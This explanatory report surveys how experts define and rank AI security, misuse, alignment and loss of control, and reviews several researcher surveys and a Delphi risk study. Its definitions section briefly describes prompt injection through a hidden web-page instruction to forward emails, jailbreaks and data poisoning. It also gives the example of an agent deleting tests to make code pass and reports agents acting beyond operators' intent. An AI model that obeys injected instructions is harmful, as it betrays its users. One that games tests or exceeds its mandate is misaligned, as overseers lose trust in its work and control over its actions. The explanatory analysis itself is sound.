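# How experts rank AI security among the priorities for the field

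## What AI security covers and what it means to rank it

AI security deals with attackers who steal, sabotage or trick AI systems, or use them to hurt others. AI safety, a larger and older field, mainly deals with systems that do harm without an attacker. Both are short of money and skilled people, so researchers, think tanks and companies have asked experts to rank the risks or the work on them. These rankings are hard to compare, partly because the meaning of "AI security" has changed within about ten years and partly because a ranking of "priorities" can answer quite different questions.

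### The terms

AI security is a broad heading for system security, misuse and adversarial robustness.

System security means protecting AI models and their weights, data, code and data centres from theft, sabotage and tampering. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. If an employee of an AI company copies the weight files and sells them to a foreign intelligence service, the buyer can run the model on its own machines and train away the safeguards without paying for the research behind the model.

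Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development. A criminal might use a chatbot to write ten thousand convincing fake letters from a bank, each tailored to its victim. The model writes well, as its makers intended, and the criminal steals nothing from the AI company.

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone crafts inputs or training data to make it fail. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page to forward the user's emails, and an AI assistant with poor robustness would follow it when reading the page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker can also plant bad examples in the training data, which researchers call data poisoning.

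Real attacks often fall into more than one of these categories. Someone who words a request so that a model doesn't refuse it (a jailbreak) defeats the model's robustness, usually in order to misuse it. A thief who has the model's weights can misuse it in the same way without a jailbreak.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A typical failure involves no malicious actor. For example, a programmer tells an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) define alignment as a propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or all of society. Two experts who both rank alignment first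 may therefore have different projects in mind. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues against treating alignment as a kind of safety, because a system can fully meet its maker's intent and still injure people.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against human intentions in a way people cannot correct. There is no settled threshold for how bad things must get before the term applies. Bengio and colleagues apply it only when a system is outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly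 defined to date", and on the loosest reading it covers a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails. That paper also reports a scale from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The scale runs from "deviation", where the harm is too small to have national consequences, through severe damage that people can contain with difficulty, to damage that is maximal and permanent.

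The distinction began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), speaking as AI minister, told the British Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had reported incidents in which agents took consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. An expert using the Apollo scale would probably classify these incidents as deviation, while one using the stricter definition might say that nobody has yet seen a loss of control.

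Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term describes the size of an outcome, whatever its cause. A pandemic that terrorists design with the help of AI could be large enough to qualify, and its cause would be misuse. A permanent loss of control over AI could also qualify, though *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cautions that it need not end in extinction or even catastrophe. People answering a questionnaire that lists "existential risk" and "misuse" as separate options therefore have to compare the size of an outcome with a cause.

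### Where safety stops and security begins

The usual dividing line between AI safety and AI security is intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain it with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob computes it again, and if the two numbers differ, he knows something went wrong. The checksum catches accidental errors but doesn't stop Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and attaches a new checksum. To detect that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The altered text may be identical in both cases, but the defences have little in common, and different people know how to build them.

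Qi and colleagues (2024) draw the distinction slightly differently in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Safety starts from the bad consequences of a failure, while security starts from a particular component or property to be protected. They suggest that this may explain why experts disagree about jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model only repeats information available in any library, someone focused on consequences has little to fear from it, but a security engineer still sees a safeguard that failed.

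Sources differ on whether misuse belongs to safety or security. Lin and colleagues put it on the boundary, and count alignment and existential threats as safety. Bengio and colleagues place misuse inside safety, since they call a system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and they keep "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. The British government puts misuse at the centre of what it calls security. An AI-designed pathogen is thus a safety problem under Bengio and colleagues' definition but a security problem under the British government's. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, complains that engineers in China translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*, and proposes a separate word, *anbao*, for security.

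### How the meaning of "AI security" widened

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the change. It is a joint paper of RAND, an American policy research institute, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. According to the paper, the field was mostly adversarial machine learning about ten years ago. The standard target was the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. An attacker who could work out which small changes to the pixels would most affect the label could produce a photograph that looked untouched to a person but that the classifier got badly wrong. Researchers also studied poisoned training data. They assumed that the model was a narrow part of some larger system, doing a bounded job such as recognising images or spotting fraud.

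Large language models undid that assumption, beginning with GPT-3 in 2020 and faster from 2023 on. Gekker and colleagues describe three consequences. First, AI systems became worth stealing. When a model served one application, a break-in affected only that application. One general model may now support a firm's customer service, software development and data analysis, and its weights are the product of research worth billions of dollars. Second, AI changed hacking by speeding up the search for software flaws and the production of convincing lies, and AI-written code can spread new flaws faster than reviewers find them. Defenders have the same tools, so it is unclear whether they or attackers gain more. Third, AI systems began to take actions. An agent with access to a company's infrastructure needs external controls on what it does as well as protection from intruders.

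The definition that Gekker and colleagues adopt covers the protection of model weights, whether models add to the risk of cyberattacks, security standards, AI tools for defenders, and the use of information-security methods to contain "potentially malicious AI agents". Ten years ago, an agent that attacks its own host would have been a problem for alignment researchers, if anyone, but security specialists now treat it as their problem too. The definition is narrower than the broad heading in another respect, because it names cyber misuse but not fraud or biological weapons.

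Some of the paper's authors stand to gain if the field is defined broadly. According to the paper's disclosure statement, three work for Irregular, which sells model testing and security audits, and a fourth co-founded a start-up that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. Independent reviewers who knew of these ties reviewed the paper for RAND. The ties are a reason to treat the recommendations with care, but they don't cast doubt on the paper's history of the term, because officials with nothing to sell have broadened its meaning in much the same way.

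### Governments take up the word

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle still said that its work "won't change", and in a written statement ten days after the renaming, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he claimed that the new name better fitted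 what the team had always done. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected in LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that ministers had cut bias out of the remit and left it unclear who would deal with a range of harms. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, feared that "security" would become a label for superficial checks on military AI. Sunak's words of 2023 support Birtwistle on the remit, but the institute's coverage of extreme risks changed less than the new name suggests. Kyle's statement still allowed for risks "from the models themselves", and in October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Narayan promised changes to a cyber security bill that would help protect organisations from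 "loss-of-control" risks.

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped "safety" from its name without adding "security". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and gave the centre the job of supporting innovation while keeping commercial systems secure to national security standards. Its evaluations were to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, took the more favourable view that the core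 mission continued under a new name.

### What "priority" can mean

An expert who calls something a priority may be answering any of three questions.

One question is which harm worries an expert most. The answer is hard to interpret because worry combines how likely a harm seems, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and how little anyone else appears to be doing about it. The expert's own job also affects her answer.

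Experts can also rank harms by likelihood or by severity. Likelihood is the probability that a harm will occur within a stated period. Severity is an expert's rating of how bad the harm would be. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the two, so a ranking by risk needs both.

The remaining question is where the next dollar or researcher should go. Surveys on this question usually have experts rate importance and tractability separately. Importance is how much solving a problem would reduce harm, and tractability is how much progress a given sum of money would produce. A very important problem can still be a poor use of the next million dollars, either because nobody knows how to make progress on it or because others have already funded the easy part.

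An invented example shows how far the answers can come apart. Imagine that a panel looks ten years ahead for one country and settles on these figures:

| Risk | Chance | Damage if it happens | Chance × damage | Damage that an extra $10 million averts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of AI-written fraud | 99% | $20 billion | $19.8 billion | $20 million |
| Theft of a leading model's weights | 30% | $100 billion | $30 billion | $600 million |
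| Pandemic designed with AI help | 2% | $5,000 billion | $100 billion | $300 million |

Fraud is the most likely of the three threats but ranks last on every other measure. Banks in this imaginary country already spend heavily to prevent it, so another $10 million would make little difference. The pandemic is the least likely but by far the most damaging, and it still ranks first when the panel multiplies likelihood by damage. Yet the next $10 million should go to protecting weights, where it would remove 2 per cent of the expected damage, compared with 0.3 per cent for the pandemic. Asked which threat worries them most, a bank's security chief might well name fraud and a virologist the pandemic, even if both accepted every figure in the table.

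Most surveys collect each answer once, but in a Delphi study the experts answer in several rounds, see one another's anonymous reasons and may revise their answers. This tends to bring the answers closer together, though agreement does not show that the shared answer is right.

Lists also differ in what they rank. Some contain harms, such as the theft of weights, and others contain pieces of work, such as building tamper-resistant hardware to store the weights. Someone who ranks the theft first may rank the hardware much lower because it would take too many years to build. Gekker and colleagues ranked pieces of work by "importance" and by "cost-effectiveness", and published a separate top ten for each. Their "importance" is an average rating of how much an area matters for advancing AI security, which is looser than the definition above. Their "cost-effectiveness" weighs that importance against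 the effort required, including the difficulty of coordinating people, and against how much others are already doing.

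## What AI researchers say worries them most

How worried AI researchers appear, and about what, depends a good deal on the survey question. When surveyors ask them to name their biggest worry about AI, the most common answer is that people will use it to do harm, but only about one in ten says so. More than half choose "substantial" or "extreme" for six dangers when surveyors give them a list and ask how much concern each one deserves.

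### One worry, in the researcher's own words

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers an open question about their worries. They work at University College London in science and technology studies, a branch of social science that looks at how research and technology develop and who gets a say in them. They think a few powerful voices dominate the public debate about AI, and they wanted to know whether that debate reflects what researchers in general believe.

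No list of AI researchers existed to sample from, so the team collected 43,325 papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post their papers. The papers appeared there between January 2020 and February 2024 under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision or computational linguistics, and had 165,226 authors in total. The team emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, sent two reminders and offered no reward. The questionnaire was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

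In total, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6 per cent, counting everyone invited who started. About 5.3 per cent of those invited finished, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3 per cent. Low rates are normal for this population. An earlier survey of AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who recruited in a similar way, had a response rate of 8 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the people who responded may still differ from the many who did not.

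Seventy-seven per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government. Seven in ten had a doctorate, and four in five described themselves as men. They worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, 11 per cent in Britain and 8 per cent in China. The questionnaire was only in English.

The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew 3,718 written answers. The team first tried software that sorts texts by topic, found it unhelpful and read the answers instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team discussed and cut to 51 before coding the whole set. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The published percentages add up to about 137, so the coders found an average of 1.4 worries per answer. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam,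 the main coder, recalls spending a summer reading the answers. She acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories but thinks the team's knowledge of current debates helped it notice distinctions that software might miss.

No worry came close to a majority. These are the four most frequent categories, followed by those that bear most directly on alignment and AI security:

| Category | Share of answers | What the coders put in it |
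|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Work lost to AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
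| Manipulation | 1.9% | Use of AI to influence or control people |
| Security | 1.2% | AI that creates or exposes security risks |
| Fraud | 0.9% | Scams and deception |

Researchers named the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4 per cent), hype (5.1 per cent), bias (4.5 per cent) and invasion of privacy (4.0 per cent) more often than existential risk, which ranked sixteenth.

The top two categories, "malicious use" and "misuse", are easy to misread. O'Donovan and colleagues use "malicious use" for what AI security usually calls misuse. Their "misuse" also includes careless and incompetent use, such as a manager letting a chatbot choose whom to dismiss. The coders had trouble keeping the two apart. The typical "misuse" answer they print refers to a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds like deliberate harm. Their example of "malicious use" is a complaint about armed forces and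 profit-hungry corporations, which are neither criminals nor members of the public. Karanam found that many respondents worried about misuse but few described a particular case, so she often could not tell who would do the harm or whether it would be intentional. She suspects that experts generally use the word as a catch-all. An unknown part of the 9.9 per cent coded as "misuse" therefore belongs under "malicious use", but adding the two figures together would count careless mistakes as deliberate attacks.

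Few answers mention system security or adversarial robustness. The "security" category holds 1.2 per cent of answers, from about 45 people, one of whom wrote that vulnerabilities are easy to exploit and that people "rarely seem to care". None of the published categories is about the theft of model weights or the poisoning of training data. The "training data" category (1.1 per cent) concerns where companies get their data and whether the creators agreed. The "performance" category (4.0 per cent) includes robustness alongside hallucinations, but its example is about confident mistakes with no attacker involved. In the summer of 2024, researchers who had attackers in mind mostly feared the misuse of AI, and few wrote about attacks on AI systems.

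One reason may be that three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities and research organisations, where few people guard a model worth stealing. The wording of the question may also have played a part. A stolen model harms the public mainly once the thief or a buyer uses it, so a respondent who feared theft could easily have written about the criminals who would use the model. The answers are also more than two years old, so they predate the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026.

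The team then compared selected worries across groups of respondents. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8 per cent against 4). Opinions about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, made a larger difference. The team left the term undefined, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Among respondents who think AGI is inevitable, 5 per cent worried about existential risk or alignment and 2 per cent about hype. Among those who don't, the figures were 1 per cent and 10 per cent. People in companies worried somewhat more than academics about hype and jobs, but Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk. The large academic majority in the sample therefore does not by itself explain the low figure for existential risk.

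### The same researchers with a list to tick

To compare researchers with the public, O'Donovan and colleagues also gave their respondents a list of negative effects that AI might have on people's lives, taken from a 2023 survey of the British public by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Respondents could tick as many as they liked. Researchers and the public chose the same three effects most often: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while researchers' was a loss of social contact.

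Cybercrime thus makes the top three when researchers can tick it, but only 1.2 per cent of the answers to the open question were coded as "security" and 0.9 per cent as "fraud". Part of the gap comes from the coding, since an answer about criminals using AI would have gone under "malicious use". The question format also contributes, because a researcher who thinks cybercrime is a real nuisance can tick it and still name unemployment in her one open answer.

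The two groups disagreed sharply about benefits. Among researchers, 87 per cent thought the benefits of AI at least balance the risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. Less than 1 per cent of researchers saw no way for AI to improve people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues call the agreement about harms surprising and see it as a chance for researchers and the public to discuss AI on more equal terms.

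The agreement is real but somewhat less impressive than it looks, because both groups chose from a list written for the public. They could share three top choices on that list and still care about quite different things that aren't on it. A technical expert may also mean something more specific than a layperson does when both tick "use of data without consent". O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely, because they surveyed researchers worldwide and the statistical agency surveyed only Britain. However, they checked whether researchers based in Britain held different views on the major issues and found no substantial differences.

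### Rating many dangers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues, asking them to judge dangers one at a time. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same across the three rounds, which makes changes in opinion easier to see.

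*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. They could also add and rate an "other" scenario. For each scenario, including "other", at least a third chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. More than half did so for each of six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality.

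The results for inequality show how much the form of the question matters. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 3.8 per cent of the answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected nine months later mentioned it. Nothing suggests that researchers had become less concerned in between. The 2023 survey let respondents rate all eleven dangers as serious, while the later one asked for a single worry, so a danger that everyone ranked second would get no mentions.

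Ratings also have a weakness. A respondent who has never thought about a scenario can read a description of it, find it alarming and mark it "substantial", and there is no limit on how many scenarios may get that mark. If every scenario on the list seriously concerns at least a third of respondents, the ratings separate the dangers only weakly and are of limited help in deciding what to work on next. Misinformation is the most consistent worry across both methods. It comes third among the open answers, is one of the three effects that researchers ticked most often, and is among the six scenarios that most raters found seriously concerning.

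AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 with 1,580 respondents but, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published the results only in September 2026. About a tenth of the people it contacted replied. The survey was smaller than both the project's own 2023 round and the survey that O'Donovan and colleagues had closed five months earlier, so AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* can't be right to call it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The paper's title also describes the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The median probability respondents gave to human extinction or lasting, severe disempowerment was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on a similar question in 2023.

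Researchers in the 2023 round also broadly agreed that research aimed at minimising the potential risks of AI should have more priority than it does. Taken literally, that includes AI security work, such as making a model harder to jailbreak or finding out whether it helps hackers. But respondents thinking of alignment would have given the same answer as those thinking of data-centre security, so the result supports more funding for risk research as a whole but doesn't show how to divide it. O’Donovan and colleagues cite a smaller survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, that has the same limitation. In it, 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing AGI, and security and alignment could each contribute to that balance.

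AI researchers with serious concerns about AI often have high hopes for it too. A 2025 Pew Research Center report compared the views of the American public with those of 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the experts were more optimistic about AI's effects on society, but both groups wanted more regulation. In Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, the largest group (41 per cent) saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought that AI able to match people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

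### Does a rare first worry mean an unlikely event?

From the 3 per cent of researchers who named existential risk, O’Donovan and colleagues draw the broad conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase they take from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They mean that researchers worry about how people deploy AI and the resulting harm, and don't treat it as a potential superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They describe the figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. Karanam goes further in her headline, asking whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answering, "Our survey suggests not".

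Respondents were unprompted and could have written about extinction, which was all over the news that summer, but nearly a quarter of the answers instead mentioned some form of bad use, whether malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical. Researchers and the public also picked out much the same harms from a list. O'Donovan and colleagues offer a possible explanation, based on a finding in the sociology of technology that the people nearest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people slightly further from it. If that holds for AI, bold predictions of doom or paradise will come mostly from executives and commentators, while the people who build and test the systems will have a wide range of smaller worries.

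The fact that few researchers name extinction as their top worry doesn't show that researchers think it unlikely. A researcher who is certain that AI will fill the internet with false news, and who gives human extinction a one in ten chance, might still answer "misinformation" because she sees it every day or thinks she can do something about it. If all 3,718 respondents held her views and answered the same way, the survey would have recorded no worry about extinction. Conversely, some of the roughly 126 people whose answers fell under existential risk may think extinction very improbable and worry about it only because it would be so terrible.

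Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 37.9 per cent of them thought the greatest risk of the next ten years was human misuse of AI, for example in cyberattacks, biological weapons or disinformation. Another 28.2 per cent chose structural effects, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, and 20.4 per cent chose misaligned AI. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Only 21 people chose misalignment, so at least twenty or so of those who thought a catastrophe that likely must have named something else as the greatest risk.

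Those twenty people's answers are consistent. Some may expect the catastrophe to come from misuse, and others may expect a machine catastrophe only after the ten years they were asked to consider. A sample of 103 is too small to establish what the profession believes, and Playtech cautions that it doesn't represent a scientific consensus. But it does show that researchers can rank misuse first and still take a catastrophe seriously.

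The much larger AI Impacts surveys point the same way, though with different respondents. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. O’Donovan and colleagues don't accept this as evidence against their reading. They object that researchers have no special knowledge of the future, that a probability hides how unsure and divided people are, and that a question about extinction leaves no room for people who see the risks of AI in other terms. They add that the organisation behind the surveys focuses on existential risk.

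Grace has answered part of this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She points out that everyone who completed the 2023 survey faced two separate questions about outcomes similar to extinction. There were four versions in all, and the median answer was 5 per cent on three of them and 10 per cent on the other, so the result doesn't depend on one oddly worded question. Her reply is a weaker answer to the complaint that researchers can't know such things, because thousands of people can give consistent answers and all be guessing. But that complaint is about whether the probabilities are right. O'Donovan and colleagues' own conclusion depends on what researchers believe, and the probabilities are better evidence of that than a list of first worries.

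Differences in wording also make the two results look further apart than they are. One AI Impacts question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". O'Donovan and colleagues split such concerns into several categories: existential risk (3.4 per cent), alignment and control (4.0 per cent), disempowerment (1.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0 per cent) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent). Together these come to 12 per cent, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. Karanam herself writes that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about keeping future AI aligned or under control.

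Other answers in the same survey also count against the claim that researchers regard AI as a normal technology. Just over half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and about a quarter disagreed. Many of them evidently expect something out of the ordinary, even though their main worry is something else. The wide spread of main worries also doesn't show that people close to the technology are less certain about it, because each researcher could be quite sure of a different danger. To test the sociologists' idea, O'Donovan and colleagues would have had to ask respondents how confident they were.

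The claim that researchers don't "prioritise" existential risk is better supported. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent when asked for a number, then not think about it again for a year. An open question can reveal that indifference in a way that a probability question can't, so its 3 per cent figure is more useful for finding out what occupies researchers from day to day.

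*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, one of the most severe and urgent risks. No published category in the O'Donovan survey covers that risk, and the nearest, worry about the speed of development, has 1.6 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from how the study was designed, since the interviewers had chosen automation as their subject and many people could agree that it was "one of" the worst risks without ranking it first. The interviewees were also a small group of prominent researchers, many of them from the companies closest to automating their own work,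 and they spoke a year after the survey, when AI was better at that work. Their most common fears were that power would become concentrated and that companies would make rapid progress out of public view.

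## How likely and how severe experts judge attacks, misuse and loss of control to be

In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland in Australia asked 272 specialists how likely and how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be. Surveys that ask how worried experts are don't separate the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the specialists gave dangerous AI capabilities about a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks about the same. Their estimate for AI that pursues its own goals was a few percentage points lower.

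These figures are less alarming than they sound because the study's definition of "catastrophe" includes a $100 billion loss as well as a million deaths. Half a year later, a panel that included trained forecasters answered questions with narrower definitions and judged the deadliest outcomes far less likely.

### The panel and its three rounds

Panel members needed either two years in a relevant job, such as AI safety or governance, or three substantial publications on the subject. Most (228 of 272) had both. The team emailed people from its database of conference participants, authors and professional contacts, and asked them to nominate colleagues. It invited 826 people this way, and 163 took part. The remaining 109 or so, about 40 per cent of the panel, must have come through a public sign-up form or appeals to professional networks.

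The panel's members came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Nearly half worked at universities and a quarter at other research organisations. Only nine worked for companies that build the most advanced AI, and twelve for governments. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from banks and other large firms. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, had no influence on the data or the analysis.

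These experts study the risks of AI for a living, whereas the surveys of worry covered researchers who had published AI papers. Many of the risk experts volunteered for a long questionnaire about AI risks, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more concerned than other experts.

This was a Delphi study in three rounds. The panel gave its first ratings in September 2025. In October, members saw charts of everyone's answers, read the anonymous comments and could revise their ratings, and they did the same in November. The team placed AI-written summaries of the comments above the originals. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

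The questionnaire carried each person's earlier answers forward to save time, so someone who left an answer unchanged may have reconsidered and kept it, or just clicked past it. The team set a threshold for agreement on other questions but not on severity, so the severity results are averages and don't amount to a consensus.

Each member rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. This keeps out guesses by people who know nothing of a subject, but it means that a different group rated each risk, from 163 people for AI systems that nobody can explain to 34 for environmental harm. Bioweapons experts and economists, for example, didn't have to weigh bioweapons against unemployment.

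### What counts as a catastrophe

According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, the main question was how likely each level of harm is "to occur from [Risk Name] over the next 5 years (2025-2030)." Experts answered by dividing 100 points among five levels. An expert who was certain that a risk would do "severe" harm could put all 100 points on that level, while one who was unsure could spread them out.

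Saeri and colleagues described each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which are set out here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
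| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy |

A risk reaches a severity level if it does so for any one kind of harm. The other seven kinds are damage to infrastructure, to property and to the environment; malicious content; unequal treatment; and violations of civil rights and of privacy. Two experts could therefore each give weapons and cyberattacks 20 points at the top level, one because she feared an engineered plague and the other because he expected ruinous bank hacks, and the average wouldn't show the difference.

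The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach. It started at $10 billion, but the six experts who tried out the questionnaire found that too low because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The team raised it to $100 billion, which left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level of their own. It is also unclear from the question whether the loss must come from one event or can build up over five years. Some experts clearly had accumulated harm in mind. One expert writing about discrimination argued that biased decisions in hiring, insurance and lending would soon cost more than $2 billion a year.

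Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent across the ten kinds of harm. They suggest that a permanent worldwide dictatorship may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that experts can picture a catastrophe more easily for security threats, such as a cyberattack that blacks out several countries, than for gradual social change, such as a slow decline in the quality of work. If they are right, the scale favours AI security risks.

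Short accounts of the study leave out much of this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summed up the result as a one in five chance that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". That figure also includes the chance of a large financial loss with no deaths. Some experts may well have had millions of deaths in mind, but nobody asked the panel about deaths alone.

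The panel filled in the scale twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make realistic and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The team left those efforts undefined because it feared that a specific budget or law would mislead experts, so one panel member may have imagined mandatory testing of every large model and another a voluntary code of conduct.

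### Five risks in a near tie

Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | People claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 84 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 68 |
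| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 71 |

"Competitive dynamics" refers to an AI race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. "Power centralization" means that whoever owns the most powerful AI gains wealth and influence at everyone else's expense. The definition of "false information" that the experts saw covers AI systems that *inadvertently* mislead people, and deliberate disinformation was a separate risk on the list. MIT's business school described "false information" as the creation and spread of sophisticated false information, which suggests intent.

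The order of the five means very little. The first and fifth differ by only 0.05 of a point in average severity. Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many new panels at random from the actual answers and records how much the average varies. All five intervals include 17 and 18 per cent, so a slightly different set of experts might easily have produced another order. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from who happened to take part, not the possibility that the experts are all wrong in the same direction.

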